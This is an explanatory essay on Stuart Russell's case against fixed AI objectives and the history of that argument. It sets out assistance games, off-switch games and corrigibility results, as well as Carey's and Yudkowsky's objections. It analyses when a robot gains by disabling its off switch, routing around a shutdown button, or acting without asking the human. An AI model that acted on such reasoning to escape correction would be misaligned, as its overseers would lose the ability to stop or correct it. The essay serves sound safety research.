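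Still, Russell was already asking where AI would lead in the late 1990s, when he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture." He came away with the impression that most of his colleagues weren't interested in AI's long-term effects. He described the workshop in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Yudkowsky did not found his institute until 2000, so Russell's interest can't have come from it.

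In the third edition, published in 2009, Russell and Norvig wrote much more about the risks of developing AI. Section 26.3 lists six. The first five, which include unemployment and a loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each. The sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages.

Russell and Norvig considered three ways this could happen. A system might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defense system detects an attack that isn't happening. It might have the wrong utility function, or its learning might turn it into something its designers never intended.

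Their example of a wrong utility function is one designed to minimize total human suffering over time. People will always find some way to suffer, even in paradise, so the machine's best decision is to end the human race as soon as possible.

This result holds even if the machine could make life very pleasant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 8 billion people suffered only one hundredth of a unit a year, or 80 million units in total. Killing everyone might cause 10 units of suffering per person, or 80 billion in total, but none afterwards. If the function doesn't discount the future, extinction scores better after 1,000 years. With a painless method, it scores better from the start.

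This is a short version of Russell's later argument, but in 2009 he and Norvig called the danger from learning the most serious of the three and spent most of the discussion on it. When discussing it, they credited Yudkowsky with the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start while recognizing that their designs may be flawed. They credited Omohundro with the idea that even an innocuous chess program could be a risk to society. They also repeated Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more computers.

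In the same passage Russell and Norvig wrote that "we can't just give a program a static utility function," because circumstances change and so do people's views about how to respond to them. A powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the day, they said, would now be fighting to bring back slavery and to take the vote away from women. Their objection was that a fixed objective goes out of date, which differs from Russell's later argument that people can't write down the right objective even for today.

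Russell and Norvig didn't think letting the machine revise its own utility function was safe either. It might read that people think it moral to kill annoying insects because insect brains are so primitive, notice that human brains are primitive compared with its own, and conclude that killing humans is moral too. They didn't resolve the dilemma, but advised that any program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards.

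### LessWrong reads the textbook

By April 2011 a LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, had quoted these pages at length and welcomed the mainstream coverage. One commenter couldn't think of a bigger boost to the legitimacy of Friendly AI. Another had not previously noticed that Good made his prediction depend on the machine being docile, because the Singularity Institute's website had left that condition out.

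A third commenter complained that the book misdescribed Yudkowsky's view. After summarizing it, Russell and Norvig had concluded that the challenge was one of mechanism design, to be met with "a system of checks and balances." Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules, such as those of an auction, so that agents pursuing their own interests produce a good result overall. The commenter was fairly sure Yudkowsky had never claimed that the challenge was mechanism design.

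Someone replied that an introductory textbook needn't use every term precisely. But AIMA spends about five pages on mechanism design in an earlier chapter, so its authors knew what the term meant. The commenter concluded that they had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without saying so. If they disagreed, he was inclined to side with them.

The complaint looks justified. Yudkowsky's chapter is about getting the goals of a single powerful machine right, and he had little faith that several machines would keep each other in check. But MIRI didn't object. In *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, posted after August 2013, MIRI quoted the sentence about mechanism design without comment and said it was happy to see "MIRI's work" getting such exposure.

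The references prove that at least one of the two authors knew of Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's work by 2009, but not which one. Norvig had spoken at the Singularity Institute's 2007 summit, where Yudkowsky and Omohundro also spoke, so he could have added the references. If the authors did misread Yudkowsky's chapter, it is hard to argue that it had persuaded them.

### Russell goes public

In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls that by the time of the third edition many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers." He says that by 2013 he was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important question facing humanity. He doesn't name these outsiders in that passage or say what he learned from them.

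Russell's first public step that year was a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), Bostrom's research group at Oxford, announced that its member Anders Sandberg would take part on August 9. Joanna Bryson, another panelist, described the session in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013). She would have called the topic AI ethics, but Russell resisted the label. The speakers wondered whether anyone would come, since the panel was on a Friday afternoon with no contributed talks after it, but the hall was full. As Bryson remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to think hard about the dangers and organize themselves, as scientists working on biological weapons had done.

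In his slides for the panel, *The Future of AI* (2013), Russell called success in AI the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last event in human history." He quoted only one earlier author, Good, and left out Good's condition about docility. He asked about best and worst cases and whether the solutions would be technical or social, but the slides contain nothing about objectives.

That November he spoke to an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction, eternal life and a visit from a superior alien civilization, and argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest. In *Human Compatible* he says the talk was his first chance to try out his ideas in public. But he had shown his line about the biggest and perhaps the last event to a full hall in Beijing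 three months earlier. He may have meant his first chance with a general audience. If this was a slip, it was a small one, but later parts of the story also depend on his memory.

In GiveWell's notes from February 2014, Russell said it was unclear how to write a utility function that wouldn't lead a machine to unacceptable decisions. Reinforcement learning might not help, he said, because someone would still have to define what triggers the reward. He said Bostrom's paperclip argument applied to both methods. He described the older worry about advanced machines as the concern of science fiction and of a fringe of the AI community, "usually lacking strong technical credentials."

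The notes don't mention MIRI or Yudkowsky, even in Russell's list of other people to talk to, which consists of Bostrom and three AI researchers. That may mean very little, because the notes are GiveWell's summary of the conversation and not a transcript. GiveWell also already knew about MIRI, since its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had published a long critique of MIRI in 2012. More revealingly, Russell said the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework, and suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two on a retreat to create one. MIRI had been trying to build such a framework for years, so either he didn't know its papers well or he didn't think they provided one.

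On April 19, 2014, the *Huffington Post* published an article by Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek, presented as a review of the film *Transcendence*. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the danger from AI outside a few small nonprofit institutes. MIRI was one of the four they listed, so Russell knew about it by that spring. From then on, he writes, he was publicly committed to the view that his own field might endanger the human race.

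### A word for the problem

Russell's first full statement of the argument was "Of Myths and Moonshine," a November 2014 comment on Edge.org in which he described how optimizers treat omitted variables. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research center that Russell advised, summarized it in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). Russell dismissed many of the arguments for worrying about AI as unconvincing, but said that critics had left the more substantial ones, by "Omohundro, Bostrom and others," largely unanswered. He wanted researchers to aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values instead of pure intelligence. He compared this to nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is part of the research itself.

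He also used the phrase "value alignment problem," and in this case the influence seems to have run from Russell to MIRI. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalled in the discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* that Russell had suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone publicly used it as a name for the field. This fits MIRI's drafts, which still had "Friendly AI" on October 23, 2014, but had switched to "aligned AI" by November 20. MIRI dropped "value" because it didn't want people to think that teaching machines human values was the whole problem.

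Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry on a website that Yudkowsky helped to create, credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem." However, someone else in the discussion asked Russell directly and reported that he denied coining it, so the term's origin remains unclear. The exchange does show that Russell and MIRI were talking to each other by the autumn of 2014.

### From Puerto Rico to Berkeley

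In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark had helped to found, held a meeting in Puerto Rico. It brought together AI researchers from universities and companies with people who had been writing about long-term risks, including Russell, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The same month, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell drafted and was the first to sign an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial." Thousands of people signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Elon Musk put up money for the research, and about 300 groups had applied for funding by the end of March. A list of research priorities accompanying the letter called for work on systems that accept correction, using MIRI's word for them, "corrigible."

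The letter made the subject respectable, which a post on LessWrong could not have done. In the *Quanta* interview, Russell said that "the community" had gradually refined its arguments over the previous few years, and that the most convincing one was about value alignment. He again used Bostrom's paper clips to illustrate it. It isn't clear whether "the community" meant AI researchers or the people he had called a fringe a year earlier.

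MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* (2016) describes the lectures and workshops that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held at MIRI's Berkeley offices from May 27 to June 17 of that year. Russell's talk there, *AI: The Story So Far*, already contained most of the argument of *Human Compatible*. He quoted Wiener's warning and illustrated it with the story of King Midas. He also pointed out that other fields, such as economics and control theory, take the objective as given, as AI does. He said that a robot with an objective has a reason to disable its off switch, and he proposed leaving the robot uncertain about what people want instead of giving it an objective.

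That summer the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell, gave Russell more than $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Ariel Conn reported the grant in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016). GiveWell had interviewed Russell two and a half years earlier while investigating the effects of AI, which may have been an early step toward the grant. Through the center, the argument gained a base in a major computer science department, funding for graduate students, and a place in the field's regular conferences. The first paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning came out the same year.

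### Adoption or a separate root

The names Russell mentioned changed as his argument developed.

| Date | Occasion | Main point | Whom he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Panel in Beijing | Success in AI may be the last event in human history | Good |
| February 2014 | GiveWell interview | Nobody knows how to write a safe utility function | Bostrom |
| April 2014 | *Huffington Post* article | Too few people study the danger | Good; MIRI, as one of four institutes |
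| November 2014 | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Optimizers neglect what the objective omits and protect themselves | Omohundro, Bostrom |
| March 2015 | Quanta Magazine interview | Machines could learn what people value from their behavior | Bostrom |
| Mid-2016 | Talk at MIRI | Several fields wrongly take the objective as given | Turing, Wiener |

Bostrom appears most often, and he is also in Russell's account of how he found his solution, told in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). In 2014, while living in Paris, Russell was on the metro to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience. He still needed a way for a machine to know what that was. A few months later he was discussing inverse reinforcement learning with Bostrom at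 a meeting in the German foreign ministry. "That was where the two things came together," he said. Machines that don't know what people want can learn it by watching what people do.

This story is the best evidence for a separate origin, because Russell did not need MIRI to tell him that a machine could infer what someone values. He introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, two years before Yudkowsky founded his institute, and then developed it with Andrew Ng. Both times, he treated it as an ordinary machine learning problem. An essay on Edge notes that economists also had related methods for estimating people's preferences from their choices.

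But in 1998 this was a technique, not a criticism of the standard model. A machine can use it to infer a reward function from someone's behavior and still follow the standard model, by maximizing that function as if it were certain to be right. By Russell's account, a conversation with Bostrom helped turn the technique into a remedy for a danger.

Wiener is a weaker candidate for the source. He stated the problem before anyone else on the list, and Russell now quotes him regularly. However, Wiener is missing from the Beijing slides, from GiveWell's notes and from the slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, in which Russell sets out the argument about misaligned values in some detail. This suggests that Russell reached the argument another way and recognized Wiener as a forerunner later, but it doesn't establish that, because speakers leave most of what they have read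 off their slides.

The case for adoption is strongest for the claim that machines will protect themselves and gather resources. Omohundro published it in 2008, the textbook cited him for a version of it in 2009, and Russell named him and Bostrom when he made the claim himself in 2014. The case is weaker for the claim that objectives leave things out, because Wiener also wrote about this at length, as Yudkowsky did, and the story of King Midas is widely known. Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, before Russell, that a machine should be uncertain about its goals, but Russell's account of the metro and the foreign ministry shows no sign of that proposal.

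MIRI may also have influenced Russell indirectly. Bostrom had learned from Yudkowsky. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, became interested in AI risk after reading Yudkowsky's essays, and Russell was on CSER's advisory board by February 2014. Russell could have learned the argument from people like these without reading LessWrong, in which case he would have had no reason to cite it.

A citation shows that an author knew of a work by a certain date, but it can't show that the work changed his mind. He may have already held the view and gone looking for a reference. A missing citation doesn't prove that he hadn't read a work either, especially if its writer had no academic post and he was trying to persuade academics. Russell told GiveWell that some of his colleagues did not take long-term AI risks seriously, so he had a motive to cite Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, over a blogger. He may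 have acted on that motive, or he may simply have found Bostrom's version better.

Russell may also have reached the argument independently, because he started from the same place as Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom. All three reasoned about a machine that maximizes expected utility, the kind of agent AIMA had described to students since 1995. Anyone who takes that agent seriously and asks what happens if its utility function is wrong will arrive at something like the argument against fixed objectives. Russell had been working with such agents since his doctoral research in the 1980s.

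Russell probably owed much of the argument about danger to Omohundro and Bostrom, and through Bostrom to Yudkowsky. There is little evidence that MIRI persuaded him directly. The technique behind his remedy was his own. As far as the documents show, he also decided independently to blame a definition of intelligence that AI shared with economics and control theory, whereas the others had mostly warned about particular machines that someone might build. Russell was also one of the two people who could change that definition in the field's main textbook.

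## Machines uncertain about human preferences as the replacement

Russell's replacement for the standard model is still an optimizing machine, but one that does not know exactly what it is supposed to optimize. *Human Compatible* gives the design as three principles, which Russell intends as a guide for the people who build AI and not as laws for machines to obey:

1. The machine has a single goal, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
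2. When it starts out, it doesn't know for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever it learns about their preferences comes, in the end, from their behavior.

Russell had shown almost the same list in his 2016 talk at MIRI, but with "human values" instead of "preferences". By preferences he means how a person would rank whole futures, and gambles between futures, so the word covers everything the person cares about. He uses "behavior" just as broadly, and in *If We Succeed* he counts commands, requests, permissions, inaction and even social structures as evidence of what people prefer.

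Under the first principle, a machine helps people get what they prefer but doesn't need to share their preferences. Someone who makes coffee every morning evidently wants coffee, and the robot's job is to help them get it, without wanting coffee itself. That job never changes, so in one sense the replacement also has a fixed objective, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The robot's estimate of the person's preferences does change, and the safety of the design depends on how closely that estimate matches what the person actually prefers.

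### Assistance games

The same paper turned the idea into mathematics. It defines a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a person and a robot who receive the same reward, although only the person knows what earns it. The game has these parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the person and to the robot
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
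- Θ, the set of preferences the person might have, one of which, θ, is the real one
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive
- *P*₀, the starting probabilities of states and preferences, which both players know
- γ, the discount factor

At each step the players see the state, act, and observe each other's actions. The person knows θ from the start. The robot begins with *P*₀ and revises its probabilities for θ each time the person acts. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together produce the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

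Inverse reinforcement learning also infers preferences from behavior, but it treats the person as an expert who acts as though nobody were watching, which rules out teaching. For example, a person who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee. In an assistance game, the person does better when the robot understands what she wants, so she has a reason to explain and demonstrate, and the robot has a reason to ask.

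Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the difference with a small game about office supplies, which Russell reuses in his books. A person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first the robot treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

An expert in the IRL sense makes whichever item she values more. If θ is 0.49, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. Her choice reduces the value of her own work by 0.02, but the information it gives the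 robot increases the value of the robot's work by 4.10.

The same totals determine when she should switch. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to a total worth 51. These are equal when θ = 41/92, about 0.446. Making two paperclips leads to a total worth 92θ, which equals 51 when θ = 51/92, about 0.554. Between those values of θ, she should make one of each. The robot's responses are still the best ones when it knows she follows this rule, so neither player has a reason to change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same fractions in their paper and use the game to prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best ones.

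They also tested teaching in a simulation in which a robot learns which parts of a map are valuable by watching someone drive through it. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach beat expert demonstrations on all three measures. An algorithm played the person, so the test showed that teaching would help but not whether people teach well. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a later paper, describes a cooking game in which the person's best move is sometimes to wait. Waiting doesn't advance the meal, but picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot.

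A robot that doesn't expect teaching can become impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes, X or Y, from blocks. The person wants X. At one point X requires a block on the side, while Y allows one on the side or on top. An IRL robot, which doesn't expect teaching, therefore treats a block on the side as twice as likely if she wants X. If it gave X a probability of *b* before she placed the block there, it raises that probability to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is 0.25, the new probability is only 0.4, so the robot goes on to complete Y. She can't prevent this, because a block on top would make the robot even more confident that she wants Y. A robot that expects her to teach would infer from a block on the side that she wants X, because someone who wanted Y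 would have put the block on top, where only Y allows it.

Solving an assistance game exactly is usually impractical, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is exponentially easier than the general problem of two partners with private information, but it is still hard. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this difficulty only for a class of games in which one well-chosen action reveals the goal.

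### The off-switch game

The coffee robot had a reason to disable its off switch because being off could only lower its score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that doesn't know *U*, the value of an action to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational person allows the action only when *U* is at least 0.

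Russell's books illustrate this with a software assistant that is about to book a hotel for its user, Harriet. Given the assistant's information, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and dropping out is worth 0. If the assistant defers to Harriet by asking first, there is a 60 percent chance that the hotel is good for her, with an average value of 30, and she approves it. Otherwise she stops the booking and the result is 0, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. The original paper does not include this example and uses bell-shaped beliefs rather than uniform ones.

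The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bad hotels, which have a 40 percent chance and an average value of −20. The assistant avoids them because Harriet uses the off switch when the booking would be bad for her. A switch that worked at random would not have this benefit. If lightning had a 10 percent chance of stopping the booking, staying exposed to it would be worth 9 to the assistant, and it would do better to protect itself.

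### When people make mistakes

Harriet may also choose wrongly. The following calculation extends the hotel example and is a derivation, not a result from the books. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, however good or bad the hotel is. When she is right, deferring is worth 18 on average. When she is wrong, she cancels the good hotels and accepts the bad ones, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. The value of deferring is then:

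(1 − *e*) × 18 + *e* × (−8) = 18 − 26*e*

This is more than 10 only if *e* is below 8/26, or about 0.31. If Harriet is wrong more often than that, the assistant should book without asking, even though it is as uncertain about her preferences as before.

A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, because people are more likely to notice a terrible hotel than a slightly disappointing one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person approves an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, Harriet approves a hotel worth −10 about 27 percent of the time but one worth −40 less than 2 percent of the time. Over the whole range she is wrong about 14 percent of the time, and deferring is worth about 16.5. If she made the same number of mistakes but was equally likely to be wrong about any hotel, deferring would be worth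 14.4. The value of deferring therefore depends on how much is at stake when people are wrong, as well as how often they are wrong.

A robot should sometimes ignore a person's attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible, because the car knows that it should drive there safely and the toddler has little idea what the switch does. The same calculation would tell a machine to override an adult if it were confident in its own judgment and rated hers as poor. Overriding her is sensible only if the machine is right about both.

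Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A machine with no information about what people want can't choose a useful action to propose. In the paper's simulations, raising the robot's uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful. This loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

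Asking is also worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the burden it places on the human. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out that the main results assume feedback imposes no burden. In the hotel example, asking is not worthwhile if the inconvenience to Harriet exceeds 8. That limit drops to 0.5 if the assistant is more confident and thinks the hotel's value is between −10 and +90.

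### Testing "if and only if"

In the textbook's introduction, Russell and Norvig write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective." Readers can check this with the hotel example. In this table, Harriet is always rational, and the assistant considers every value in the range equally likely.

| Assistant's belief about the hotel | Book at once | Drop out | Defer | Gain over the best alternative |
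|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −60 to +40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| +10 to +60 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Exactly +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When the range is +10 to +60, the assistant is quite uncertain about Harriet's preferences but gains nothing by asking, because she would approve the hotel whatever its exact value. The theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues requires the robot to assign some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The "if" half of the textbook's sentence is therefore false as written, because uncertainty alone is not enough.

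Taken literally, the "only if" half fails too. The assistant might know Harriet's preferences perfectly but not know about building work next door to the hotel. If she knows about it, the assistant gains by letting her decide. A footnote in the off-switch paper notes that a robot that knows exactly what someone wants may still lack a fact that would show its plan to be disastrous. The relevant uncertainty is about the value of the action, whether it comes from preferences or from facts.

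In the simple game, where the robot is uncertain only about preferences, that uncertainty is necessary for a positive gain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people make mistakes, deferring to them is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty, and is best for an uncertain robot only under a further condition.

By 2022 Russell was making the weaker claim that an uncertain robot has a "nonnegative incentive" to allow itself to be switched off. This is correct if the person is rational, and it covers the rows of the table where the gain is zero. It still fails if Harriet is wrong more than 31 percent of the time, because deferring to her is then worse than booking at once. A more accurate version would include the two conditions that engineers would have to establish. A machine gains by leaving its off switch alone when it thinks its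 action could turn out either well or badly and the person is good enough at telling which.

### A switch for when the machine is wrong

In MIRI's "Corrigibility" (2015), Soares and his co-authors had instead started with a machine that already has a utility function and looked for a way to make it accept shutdown. According to Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), they wanted a machine that would shut down when someone pressed the button, would not prevent people from pressing it, would not press it itself, and would not build other machines that ignored it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the best Soares's group could do was make the machine indifferent to the button. The off-switch game seems to do better, since the robot gains by keeping its switch.

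But MIRI wanted a last resort for a machine whose reasoning had already gone wrong, and the robot in the off-switch game leaves its off switch enabled because its reasoning is sound. Carey, who had MIRI's support, built a game to show what happens when a robot's reasoning is faulty. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates +54 instead of −50.

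A faulty robot takes the risky path whatever anyone tells it. The person then loses 50 in 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than she can make up in the others. Adding a shutdown button partway along the path doesn't help. The faulty robot is uncertain about her preferences, as Russell recommends, but it calculates that continuing is better under both of the possibilities it considers.

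If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the person can protect herself. She tells the robot to take the safe path. A working robot does so and earns 1, and she shuts down any robot that takes the risky path. The game is then worth 0.9 to her. But if the robot can find a way around the place where the button works, faulty robots will use it. Carey tried to remove this incentive by giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. The success of this fix depended on whether going around the button slightly lowered or slightly raised the robot's reward.

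One could reply that the designers should have made the robot uncertain about its own code as well. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which nobody can compute. Real systems will use shortcuts, which can contain errors. Russell grants part of this when he writes that one of the guarantees for assistance games needs "certain assumptions about the support and bias" of the robot's starting beliefs. The assumption about support is needed because a robot that starts by giving the truth a probability of zero can never learn it.

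Carey objects to relying on uncertainty alone, not to assistance games themselves, and his objection seems right. He wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that still works when the rest of the system is faulty. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

### Learning enough to stop asking

On Arbital, Yudkowsky made a related objection that he called the problem of "fully updated deference." An uncertain machine defers to a person's objections because they contain information about what she wants. Once it has learned everything it can about her preferences, or can learn about them more easily elsewhere, it gets nothing new from her objections and has no further reason to defer. If what it has learned is subtly wrong, she can no longer correct it.

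The hotel example shows how this could happen. Suppose the assistant can work out a hotel's exact value to Harriet by reading her old messages. It can then book only the good hotels, for an average value of 18, without asking her. If she makes mistakes 10 percent of the time, asking her is worth only 15.4, so the assistant does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that a robot with other sources of information may have a reason to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

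A defender can correctly answer that Harriet loses nothing if an assistant really knows her preferences, because it will do what she wants. But she can't easily tell such an assistant from one that is equally sure and mistaken, since both stop asking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar point about overconfident agents. It also conjectures, without proof, that machines with settled goals, rather than uncertain ones, will be the norm in practice.

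The same paper describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that would avoid the problem. He wants to build agents with incomplete preferences, which have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. Such an agent's reason to accept shutdown would not depend on uncertainty, so learning more would not remove it.

### What the person cannot see

The early off-switch games assume the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, dropped this assumption and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person can do better by not always deferring to her.

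In their main example, an assistant has code that would delete files from a person's computer. The computer runs either version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the result is worth 0.

| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
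|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average over both versions is 1. The assistant can raise this to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4, by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused.

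The assistant isn't working against her here, and the worst that can happen if it bypasses her is a harmless failure. But one can no longer assume that a well-designed assistant will always leave the decision to a rational person. This matters more for advanced machines, which are likely to know many things people don't.

If the assistant tells her which code it has, she can make the right choice in all four cases, and always asking is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer without any loss. They also give examples in which the assistant defers less when the person is better informed, or when it can send her one more message. Giving people somewhat more information therefore does not reliably make machines more deferential, even though it never lowers the value that two ideal players can achieve.

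### Whether there is a preference to learn

All of these games assume that the person has a definite θ. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that she may not have one. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it argues that if some values can't be measured on a common scale, there is no true utility function for the machine to estimate. In that case, being uncertain about which function is correct doesn't help.

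One response is to change the mathematics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game and, as its title suggests, doesn't assume that people can rank every pair of options. This keeps the assistance-game framework but drops the single number that made the hotel example simple.

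Even if people have definite preferences, their behavior may be a poor guide to them. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed the loser of a chess game was perfectly rational might conclude that he wanted to lose. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the usual models of how people choose are wrong in most applications, and the errors can lead to large mistakes about what people want. People's preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine should help a person as she is in 2022 or as she will be in 2035, and warns that the machine might gradually shape her preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He lists these as open research problems.

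### An assistant that builds houses

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on tiny problems, usually with about ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from blocks on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. The researchers fixed this scoring rule in advance, but the assistant doesn't know which of its actions will score. It has to find out which house the person wants, which is a much narrower question than what she cares about in life.

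They first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. It did slightly better when they rewarded it only for its own blocks. But they warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

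AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. In those games, the program is given the rules and can calculate who has won. The assistant in Minecraft can't calculate the score or the person's next move from rules, so a neural network estimates both for the search.

The network needs a realistic simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behavior. Models that simply maximized the score built much faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation of the recordings with some planning, and used it to compare assistants over 1,000 houses:

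| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about a quarter of her actions. The difference in how much of the house got finished is within the margin of error. The two rival assistants were trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. The comparison leaves out the later stage that uses human ratings, because Laidlaw and colleagues found it hard to apply to this game. The results therefore don't show that assistance games beat the full method used to train language models.

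In a final test, real people built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with three different helpers in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human player 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break themselves. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It used the broken blocks as evidence about the house the person wanted, just as the hotel assistant waits for Harriet because her response is evidence about what she wants. But the Minecraft assistant had no off switch to disable, so the experiment tested whether it learned from corrections, not whether it would try to avoid them.

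## The argument in Human Compatible and other popular books

*Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, six years after Russell first raised the subject with his colleagues in Beijing. In the preface, Russell says he wrote it for a general audience but also hopes it will lead AI specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions." The first three chapters explain what intelligence is and how AI might progress. Chapters 4 to 6 cover the misuse of AI, the danger from machines more capable than people, and the objections of people who dismiss that danger. The last four present his replacement for the standard model, which is based on three principles. The chapter on the danger is 13 pages long, and the chapter answering objections is twice as long.

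### Aliens, gorillas and King Midas

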